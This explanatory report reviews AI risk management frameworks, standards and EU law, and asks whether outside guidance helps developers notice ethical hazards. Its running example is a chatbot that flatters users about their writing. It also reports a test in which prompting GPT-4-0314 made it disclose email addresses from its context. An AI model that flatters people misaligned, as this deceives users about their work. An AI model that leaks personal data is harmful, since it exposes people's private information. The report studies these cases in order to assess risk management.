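# AI risk management frameworks and whether outside guidance helps developers foresee ethical problems

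## What AI risk management is, and what outside guidance could change

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, judging how likely and serious it is, and reducing it, both before release and while people use the system. Its methods come largely from older fields such as machinery and medical devices. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have since adapted them for AI, and some of these versions are now legally binding.

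All of them address the problem of noticing what could go wrong when a team has built an AI system and plans to release it soon. The developers know the system best, but they also have a deadline and may share the same blind spots. External guidance means help or instruction from outside the development team, such as a published framework, a training course or an auditor's visit. There is plenty of guidance, but much less evidence about whether it makes a difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of research on general-purpose AI, identifies gaps in the evidence, including how well measures against risk work in real use, how to get developers to adopt them, and how far companies keep their voluntary commitments.

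### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary of risk management is older than AI policy. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards, set it out in *Safety aspects* (2014) for people who draft product safety rules. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether the damaging event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken measures to reduce it. Because some risk always remains, the aim is a "tolerable" level. ISO/IEC tie that level to the current values of society, so engineers cannot determine it from test results.

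ISO/IEC limit harm to damage to people's health, property or the environment. Under that definition, a recruitment program that unfairly rejects older applicants may not count as harmful. AI policy uses a broader concept of harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, for example, describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In AI governance, harm therefore means injury to people's health, safety, rights or interests.

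Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that comments on people's writing. It might miscount the syllables in a poem, or a security flaw might expose one user's drafts to another. These are technical hazards, which concern how the system performs. An ethical hazard is the potential for unfair, deceptive, intrusive or disempowering effects, and it can arise even when the system works as designed. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that human raters like, and people like praise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and receives only compliments. Someone who consults such a chatbot before sending a manuscript to a publisher comes away with a false picture of the work, even though the system did what its training rewarded. A team that tested the product by measuring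 user satisfaction would count the flattery as a success.

The line between the two is not sharp. The company could reply that it wanted honest feedback all along, which would make flattery a malfunction. Still, most classifications of AI risks draw a similar line. In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) found that the frameworks they reviewed share a division between technical and non-technical risks. One classification in their overview puts fairness, privacy and the degree of automation under ethics, and security, hardware and technological maturity under reliability. In practice, a team can find many technical hazards through performance tests, but to find the flattery, somebody has to ask how the praise affects the person who receives it.

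### The risk management cycle

The best-known general procedure comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a guideline known as ISO 31000 and meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. An organisation first sets the context by defining the activity, whom it affects, and how much risk would be too much. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and evaluates the results against the limits it set. Next, it treats the risks by choosing and carrying out measures, and monitors those measures because they do not always work as intended. Throughout, it consults the people concerned and keeps records. People call the procedure a cycle because the organisation can return to any earlier step when it learns something new.

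For the writing chatbot, the team would first decide how much unearned praise is too much. It would then look for such praise, estimate how often it occurs and how much it harms users, compare that with the limit, and act. ISO/IEC rank design changes first among possible measures, then guards and protective devices, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. So the company should retrain the model to be candid before it considers a filter, and it should not rely only on a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes.

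ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and because its guideline concerns risks that organisations face, the objectives are the organisation's own. A company may include its users' interests among them, and ISO counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder. This matters for ethical hazards because a company could follow every step of the cycle faithfully and still rank flattery as a minor risk, reasoning that flattered customers keep paying. Outside bodies also cannot certify that an organisation complies with ISO 31000, because ISO offers it only as guidance.

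### From principles to risk frameworks and law

Before AI governance turned to risk management, it relied mostly on principles. Between about 2016 and 2019, governments, companies and research groups mostly published principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 such initiatives. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the major ones, which ranged in length from 75 words by Microsoft to over 100,000 by the engineering association IEEE. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. Only two included any technical explanation, and both included little.

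Hagendorff's answer to whether such guidelines affect developers' decisions was "No, most often not", chiefly because ethics has only weak enforcement mechanisms. Hagendorff describes the paper's perspective as theoretical, so this judgement is a weaker reason to expect little from principles than a measurement would be.

Mittelstadt gave a fuller explanation by comparing AI development with medicine, which has used similar principles for decades. Doctors share with their patients the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they owe patients legal duties. Their profession has worked out norms over a long history. Ethics committees, licensing schemes and codes of conduct turn principles into daily practice, and professional bodies can punish those who ignore them. AI developers had nothing comparable, so each team that committed to "fairness" had to decide for itself what fairness required.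 Outside guidance could plausibly supply some of the missing methods and sanctions, but it is harder to see how it could give a lender a common aim with the applicants its software rejects.

Later documents set out what organisations should do as well as what they should value. Irigoyen and colleagues recount how a European expert group turned its 2019 ethics guidelines into seven practical requirements, and how legislators built on these in the AI Act, which imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO wrote voluntary frameworks that apply risk management to AI. South Korea and California have also passed laws. Companies now work under principles, voluntary frameworks and statutes at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to tell in detail how the new legal requirements will affect risk management or outcomes.

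### Forms of outside guidance

Outside guidance can range from a document on a website to a rule enforced by fines. The table lists the types of guidance from least to most binding on a development team.

| Form | What the outsider provides | Hold over the team |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Principles, a framework or a standard | None; the team may never open it |
| Checklist or worked examples | Questions to answer, or past cases to compare | None, unless an employer makes completion a condition of release |
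| Training | Instruction, practice and feedback | Compulsory attendance at most |
| Review panel | Questions and advice about the particular system | Anything from advice to a veto |
| Independent auditor | A judgement against stated criteria | An adverse finding, which others may act on |
| Regulator with penalties | Binding rules and inspection | Orders, fines or a ban on sale |

This ranks the forms by power, not by benefit. A well-chosen example might teach a developer more than an inspector who reads only the paperwork. The forms also combine, as when a law requires an audit and the auditor works from a checklist.

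Guidance can also be "outside" to different degrees. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools that help developers deal with ethical issues. Ten of the tools were software toolkits, six were documentation formats, five were workshop guides or playbooks, and only three were third-party reviews. Industry had created 15 of the 27, so guidance from outside the team can still come from a company with its own products to sell. Review panels, too, often sit inside the company whose systems they review.

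### Accountability

Noticing a hazard is different from having to answer for it, which is loosely called "accountability". Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. The mechanism is easier to check for than the virtue, which almost any company can claim.

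The standard definition of the mechanism comes from an earlier article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them because without the possibility of a sanction the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and a different body may impose them. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

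Much of what AI companies call accountability falls short of this. Many publish a "model card", a document about how they trained and tested a model and what its limits are. This transparency gives a forum information it can use, but does not create a forum. Consulting affected communities before release is not accountability in Bovens's sense either, because he treats accountability as looking back on conduct and consultation as an input to decisions not yet made. Texts, checklists and training involve no forum. An auditor can question and judge, but usually depends on a regulator, a customer or the press to impose consequences.

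AI adds its own difficulties. In *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023) identify justification as the difficult part, because developers often cannot explain why a complex model produced a given output. Someone must also answer for harm from systems that work correctly, where there is no fault to trace. When a developer of general-purpose AI decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, no established mechanism exists for checking that decision before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

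### Four steps from noticing to answering

Guidance can help at four steps: noticing a hazard, recording it, changing the system because of it, and answering for it to someone outside. With the chatbot, an engineer notices that it praises everything and enters the problem in the risk register, a list of known risks with a person responsible for each. The team then retrains the model, and the company explains what it found and did to an outside body that can question it and impose consequences.

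This process can fail at any step. The engineer may keep quiet because the launch is close. The register may list the risk without assigning anyone to it. The team may decide that a disclaimer is enough. If the team does retrain the model, users benefit, but the company may never tell anyone, in which case accountability does not improve. A company can even do well at the last step without having managed the first. If an auditor's criteria cover only error rates and data security, the company can answer every question and a chatbot that flatters users will still pass.

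For this reason, a good result at one step is weak evidence about the next, and research on guidance has often evaluated only the early steps. Berman and colleagues define a tool's effectiveness as a causal link between its use and the desired outcome in a given setting. Only four of the 37 publications they reviewed discussed effectiveness directly. Most evaluations dealt with usability, or how easily people could use the tool. But a tool can be easy to use without changing what developers do or build. Many designers wanted their tools to fit into existing routines, which is an odd goal if the tools are needed because those routines miss problems. The review covered only public documents, so companies may have better evaluations they have not released.

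Each kind of evidence covers only some of the four steps. The text of a law or framework shows what an organisation ought to do, but not what it did. Theory and the experience of older industries suggest why guidance might work or fail. An experiment can establish that guidance causes people to notice more hazards, because the researcher decides who receives it. However, the participants are often students, or practitioners working alone on a public dataset with no launch date to meet. Surveys and interviews reveal pressures that appear in no document, though they rely on memory and candour. Public records, such as published impact assessments and audits, show what organisations filed and which ones filed nothing, but not the hazards that nobody wrote down. A case report from a company can follow one hazard from discovery to a changed product, but the company usually picks the case.

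## What voluntary frameworks and standards ask organisations to do

Organisations can adopt a published framework or standard for managing AI risk even when no law requires them to manage it. NIST wrote the best-known framework, and ISO and IEC have issued a family of standards. The UK government and the US bank supervisors have added guidance for their own fields. These texts show which of the four steps organisations are meant to take, but contain no data on whether any do. They also give far more detail on recording hazards than on answering to outsiders for them.

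### The NIST framework

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. According to NIST, more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. Anyone may use all or part of it. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, for example that staff have received training, and the organisation decides how to achieve it.

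Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and staff know who does what. Under Govern 2.2, the "organization's personnel and partners receive AI risk management training" so that they can carry out their duties under its policies. The provision does not specify what the training should contain or whether anyone should test what people learned, so an hour on how to fill in the company's risk form might count. Govern 5.1 calls for policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback from those external to the team" about effects on individuals and society. Under Govern 5.2, the developers then regularly build "adjudicated" feedback into the system. Somebody has to rule on the feedback before the developers act on it, but NIST does not specify who.

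In the Map function, a team works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. NIST asks for this work because the people in charge of one stage of an AI project often cannot see the other stages, and an early choice of objective can change how the system affects people much later. With the chatbot that comments on people's writing, for example, the engineers who decide to reward high user ratings may never meet the novelist who relies on its praise.

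The Map function has five categories. Under Map 1 the team documents the intended purpose, the types of user and what they expect, the relevant laws and norms, the setting, and the possible good and bad effects on individuals, communities and society. It also writes down its assumptions. People from several disciplines and backgrounds should take part, and the organisation should document that they did. Map 1.6 covers requirements, such as "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". A comparable requirement for the chatbot might be that it gives an honest opinion of a draft.

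Map 2 covers the system's tasks, the limits of its knowledge, and how people will use and oversee its output. Under Map 3, organisations weigh benefits against costs. NIST includes non-financial costs and those that come from the system's "functionality" as well as its errors, so a team that follows the text closely has to consider harm from a chatbot that works as designed. Map 4 applies the same analysis to data and software from other companies.

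Under Map 5, the team documents the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team, among other evidence. Map 5.2 calls for staff and procedures for regular contact with "relevant AI actors" and for "integrating feedback about positive, negative, and unanticipated impacts". NIST is unclear about who counts as an actor. Its *Executive Summary* (2023) borrows a definition that covers people who play an active role in a system's life, which excludes a rejected job applicant, but elsewhere in the Core NIST counts affected communities as actors. A company that spoke only to its paying customers could probably argue that it had complied.

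After completing Map, an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Map could therefore lead a team to drop a project before spending much money on it. But 15 of its 18 subcategories call for the organisation to document something, and only a few concern how to discover effects that nobody on the team has thought of. In its suggested actions for Map, NIST gives teams the sound advice to consider unanticipated and downstream factors, but this advice doesn't explain how to find them.

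Measure covers testing. The team chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. This documentation matters for ethical hazards, which teams can easily leave out because they are hard to quantify. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors, so a colleague from another team is enough. The organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets a company with a high risk tolerance consult them less.

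Under Manage, the organisation acts on the results. It decides whether development or release should proceed, ranks the risks, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also documents the residual risk for buyers and users, and assigns people who can switch the system off. Under Manage 4.3, the organisation informs affected communities of incidents and errors. This is the closest the framework comes to the fourth step, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because the communities only receive information.

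However, other bodies can attach consequences to the framework. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that Colorado's original AI law recognised the framework as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. Its own page listed no version 2.0 in 2026, although some websites report that one is already out. According to the notice on the framework's executive summary, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Since 2023, NIST has supplemented version 1.0 with a profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, with 12 risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions by Dhiman's count. In April 2026 it also published a concept note for a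 profile on critical infrastructure.

Diversity is the only one of the three subjects named in the Core's categories and subcategories. Govern 3 gives priority to workforce diversity and inclusion, and under Map 1.2 the people who establish context should reflect demographic diversity. NIST argued for this partly on the grounds that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which can help them notice problems. The Core offers no test of that claim. If NIST deletes these passages without replacing them, the framework will give less guidance on who should look for hazards. The subcategories on training and outside feedback mention none of the three subjects, so NIST has no obvious reason under the instruction to cut them.

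### The ISO and IEC standards

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard, covering an organisation's policies and procedures. An outside body can certify an organisation against it, but not against the NIST framework. Its main clauses state requirements with the word "shall", whereas the NIST framework describes desirable results.

A company that adopts the standard has to produce specific documents. Top management writes an AI policy. The company sets criteria for acceptable risk and defines a risk assessment process that should give consistent results when repeated. For each risk that needs treatment, it chooses controls, which are measures that change or contain the risk, and compares them with a reference list in an annex. Dhiman counts 38 controls on that list, under nine objectives. The company then writes a "statement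 of applicability" explaining why it included or left out each control. A designated manager has to approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

The approval has some value because, if the writing chatbot still flatters people at release, a later investigator can find out which manager agreed to that. But the manager works for the company, which also wrote the criteria.

Like ISO 31000, the standard starts from the company's own objectives, and the company looks for risks that help or hinder its "AI objectives". The analysis must also cover consequences for individuals and societies, and the company must define a process for assessing how its AI systems affect them, including through foreseeable misuse. A company that ranked flattery by its AI system as a minor risk because customers keep paying would have skipped part of the required analysis.

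ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. Irigoyen and colleagues describe it as a set of techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating such risks, in line with ISO 31000. They label both it and ISO/IEC 42001 "certifiable", but only ISO/IEC 42001 is. An organisation that applies ISO/IEC 23894 should end up with a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks, but not a certificate.

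The other companion, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is the most useful of the three for finding ethical hazards because it begins with a particular system and the people around it. The organisation writes an assessment that describes the system, its data and models, its intended and unintended uses, and the places and languages in which people will use it. The assessment also identifies the people directly affected and other interested parties, sets out benefits and harms, considers failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists measures in response. One annex classifies harms and benefits, and another supplies a template. ISO/IEC recommend assessments throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed.

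ISO/IEC also advise organisations to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and to define an approval process. For the chatbot, the company might decide in advance that advice to people in distress is a sensitive use that needs a senior manager's approval. This is all guidance, so the organisation decides how thorough the assessment is and who approves it.

### The UK toolkit for project teams

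Most of these documents are written for organisations, but the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, is for people running individual public-sector projects. It contains a guide, a long list of questions, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard for monitoring them. The questions fall into nine categories, including fairness, security, and whether people can contest a decision and obtain redress. Many are concrete, such as whether a variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic like race or sex.

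The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two scores. The likelihood scale has numerical bands, from under 5% for a score of 1 to over 80% for a score of 5. The impact scale also has numerical bands for financial loss, from under £10,000 (negligible) to over £1 million (catastrophic). For "equity and fairness", it uses verbal levels instead, from "no change" through "slight", "noticeable" and "significant" to "severe" negative impact.

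Suppose a department gives jobseekers a chatbot that comments on their application letters, and the team is almost certain that it will flatter them, so the likelihood score is 5. One assessor might call the effect slight and another significant, which would make the total either 10 or 20. The toolkit tells teams to consult experts and stakeholders about effects they cannot quantify. That may narrow the gap, but the final number will still look more exact than the judgement behind it. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, cites earlier research showing that qualitative risk matrices of this general type produce arbitrary and inconsistent results. Huwyler's paper promotes a rival method based on financial loss, but the effect of unearned praise would also be hard to value in money.

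The team then compares the score with the department's "risk appetite", which the departmental board should ideally have approved. The toolkit gives sample definitions for departments to adapt, on a scale from "averse" to "eager". At the eager end of the fairness scale, a department would consider projects with a high risk of unfair discrimination if they promised exceptional benefits and the team took steps to minimise the risk. The toolkit also directs teams to equality law, which may rule out such a project whatever the department's appetite.

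The toolkit's suggested treatments include tests by external experts and by people independent of the project team, the latter to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work already paid for. It also suggests telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk, which it classes as transferring the risk. ISO and IEC's guide to product safety, by contrast, puts information for users last among protective measures. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it, but this doesn't give the service a veto over projects.

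### Independent challenge in banks

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades, for instance to estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2026 the three US federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of such models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

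The central idea in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. They may work for the bank, but they come from outside the team that built the model. NIST's Measure 1.3 does not require assessors to have such standing, so an assessor could satisfy it by writing a report that the developers ignore.

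The supervisors describe all this as sound practice, but it is optional, and a bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Validation, the check on whether a model works as expected, generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model earlier under closer control.

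The guidance is also narrow in scope. It defines "model risk" as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that unfairly refuses loans is a problem to the extent that the refusals cost money. The supervisors exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing, and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its customer chatbot.

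### How the texts compare

| Text | Who applies it | What they examine | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to | The organisation's handling of risk, and its systems | The organisation, with outside assessors if it wants them | Nothing under the framework itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Policies and procedures | Internal auditors, plus a certification body if the organisation seeks a certificate | Corrective action; refusal or loss of the certificate |
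| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that want help with AI risk | How they identify and treat risks | The organisation | Nothing under the guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Organisations that assess an AI system's effects | A system's effects on people and society | Whoever the organisation appoints to approve the assessment | Nothing under the guidance |
| UK toolkit | Public-sector project teams | A particular project | The team and its department | No penalty of its own; the department's rules and the law still apply |
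| US bank guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Individual models and their combined risk | Objective experts inside or outside the bank | No criticism for departure alone; possible action over unsafe practice or a breach of law |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 offers a route to a formal verdict from an outside body, and that verdict concerns the organisation.

### Certifying the procedure and not the system

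ANSI, the American standards institute, says ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services". An independent body verifies the company's internal management system. The company behind the flattering chatbot could therefore hold a valid certificate if its risk process, its impact assessment and a manager's acceptance of the residual risk met the standard's requirements.

Huwyler objects that NIST and ISO/IEC both call for risk assessment but leave the method to the organisation. ISO/IEC say in the introduction to their standard that it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and they invite organisations to draw on other standards and their own experience.

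*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows why the choice of method matters, using a worked example about the risk that a language model reveals personal data. The example draws on published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to get it to disclose them. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% when it contained one, and 84% when it contained three. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully record that it had looked for leaks and found none, and its records would look as complete as those of a company that had run all three.

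Two honest teams can follow the same framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. This holds even though GPT-4-0314 is long out of date and Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a commercial interest in the broader claim that published frameworks are not enough. They work for an AI audit firm and keep most of its severity thresholds private.

The criticism applies less to the NIST framework than to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's Measure 2.6 addresses how the system behaves. It describes a system that has been demonstrated to be safe, with residual risk within the organisation's tolerance. The weakness is that the organisation sets the tolerance, runs the demonstration and need not show either to anyone.

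Defenders of flexible procedure have a good case too. ISO/IEC wrote their standard for any organisation of any size, and NIST intended its framework for every sector and use. A test that suits a medical scanner would make no sense for a spam filter. The bank supervisors similarly argue that a practice that works at one bank may fail at another with different risks. AI systems also change after release, through updates or continued learning. A certificate for a product's behaviour in March might be out of date by September, whereas a company with a working procedure would at least test the product again.

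This is a persuasive reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker one for letting a company set its own pass mark and keep the results private. For high-risk systems, the EU instead sets legal requirements for the system itself, supported by harmonised European standards. Dhiman stresses that a voluntary ISO/IEC certificate cannot replace conformity with those requirements.

### Whether certification changes outcomes

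A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an outside body found the required procedures in place. According to Dhiman, it typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The certificate therefore also gives some assurance that the company has kept following the procedures. The standard dates only from December 2023, and DQS, which sells certification, reports that the number of certified organisations is still growing.

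None of that shows whether certified companies notice more hazards or release less harmful systems. A simple comparison with uncertified companies could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Comparing the same company before and after certification would help, but certification encourages staff to write things down, so a researcher who counted entries in the risk register could report an improvement even if the product hadn't changed. A convincing study would have to test the systems or track harm to their users.

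Some of the relevant evidence may already exist inside companies, because an organisation that follows the standard has to plan how it will evaluate whether its actions against risks work. But even the requirement to make its AI policy and list of controls available to interested parties applies only "as appropriate", and the organisation judges what is appropriate.

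## What European Union law requires of high-risk AI systems

Voluntary frameworks mostly let organisations choose their own tests and pass marks. The EU's AI Act limits that freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. A system's provider is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and keep records that an authority can inspect.

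These duties do not apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Nobody can yet measure whether the duties lead providers to notice more hazards or change more systems, so the evidence so far consists of the legal text and the technical standards that spell it out.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

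The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The second level is high-risk systems, which are legal but face the strictest requirements. The third level covers systems with transparency requirements, such as labelling synthetic images, and the fourth covers systems with hardly any requirements under the Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

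A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, as with some AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Or its intended use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. A provider can still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk. The provider must then write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask.

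Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what people will use it for. A chatbot that comments on people's writing would normally fall outside the high-risk list, so its maker would have no legal duty to run a risk process that might reveal that it flatters them. If the company sold the same chatbot to schools for marking exams, it would have that duty. Lawmakers have anticipated some of the problems themselves by deciding which uses are dangerous, and the Act does little to prompt teams whose products are not on the list to look further.

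### What Article 9 requires of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the main provision on risk as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider has to set up a four-part risk management system, document it, and keep reviewing it for as long as the AI system is in use.

First, the provider identifies and analyses the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Article 9 does not define how hard the provider has to look. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective test, under which a provider could not plead ignorance of a risk that a competent provider would have foreseen. Outside guidance might have an unintended effect here, because a company will find it hard to call a risk unforeseeable once a public list of AI hazards describes it. Regulators and courts will have to settle how far this goes,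 and they have had no cases under Article 9 to decide.

Second, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs should expect that some employer will try it on applicants for management jobs.

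Third, it evaluates other risks that come to light through monitoring after release. Fourth, it adopts measures against the risks. The drafting here is slightly untidy, because the fourth part refers only to the risks found in the first, which are those of intended use. A later paragraph, however, calls for eliminating or reducing the risks identified and evaluated in all the parts, so a provider would have a weak argument that it must assess misuse but need not act on it.

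The same paragraph puts the measures in order. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls where appropriate for the risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, the information they need and, in some cases, training. ISO and IEC's guide to product safety uses the same order.

The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must both be "judged to be acceptable". The sentence does not specify who makes this judgment, but in practice it has to be the provider, at least until an authority disagrees.

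Providers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have already defined. This is stricter than anything in the NIST framework. A team that sees a 6% error rate and only then sets the limit at 7% would break the rule. But the provider still chooses which tests to run. In the case of the leaked email addresses that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe, a company could have set a 1% limit in advance, run only the test without an example of a leak in the prompt, and passed.

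Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, applicants may resent having software read their letters at all, or employers may use cheap screening as a reason to close their recruitment departments. No redesign of the tool would remove those effects, so the provider can leave them out of its risk management. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 does not require it to consult them or anyone else outside the company.

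### What deployers must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, some deployers must make their own assessment of how a high-risk system listed in Annex III will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to most private employers, so a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment, even though a city council using the same tool does. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

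The deployer describes how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It names the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how to complain. The deployer updates this information if any of it changes.

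The Article 27 assessment is the part of the Act closest to the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42005 recommends, and its questions about groups and specific harms could well help an organisation notice a problem. For example, a provider may know that its tool handles career breaks badly, but only the council knows that it is about to recruit carers, many of whom have taken such breaks. However, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case or one that the provider wrote, and a copied assessment is unlikely to identify anything new. Article 27 does not itself require the deployer to consult the people affected. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, but does not have to wait for its approval.

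The 2026 amendment lightened this duty. A deployer that has already assessed a system under data protection law may now cite or copy the relevant parts of that assessment. The Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This saves work, but data protection assessments were designed around personal data, and people can be treated unfairly even when an employer handles their data flawlessly.

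Article 4 of the Act covers "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge that people need to make informed decisions about AI. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their staff already know and the people on whom they will use the system, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an obligation of means, so an employer complies by making a suitable effort, whatever the staff learn.

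The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and reports from stakeholders that a strict duty did not suit every organisation. As with NIST's provision on training, a short online course might be enough. The evaluations of training are better evidence than the law of whether such courses help anyone foresee an ethical problem.

### Who checks compliance

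Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider does this itself. The European Parliament and Council note in the 2026 amendment that, among these uses, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions. A company that makes a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own tool and declares that it complies. If the company also seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which is voluntary, it will undergo more outside auditing before release than the Act requires, though the auditors examine its procedures and not the tool.

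AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure that already applies to the product, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

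Once a system is on sale, market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose penalties. The AI Office does the same for some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The provider's technical documentation must be clear and complete enough for authorities to assess compliance. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider for it where necessary.

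This is accountability in Bovens's sense, which neither NIST nor ISO and IEC could create. For self-assessed systems, though, it begins only when an authority decides to look into one. That is more likely after a complaint, but rejected job applicants seldom learn that software was involved, let alone that it treated other people better.

### The draft standard on risk management

Article 9 leaves a good deal open, and the EU intends technical standards to fill the gaps. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews what they write and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding law. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* states that this presumption covers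 only the requirements that the standard addresses. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

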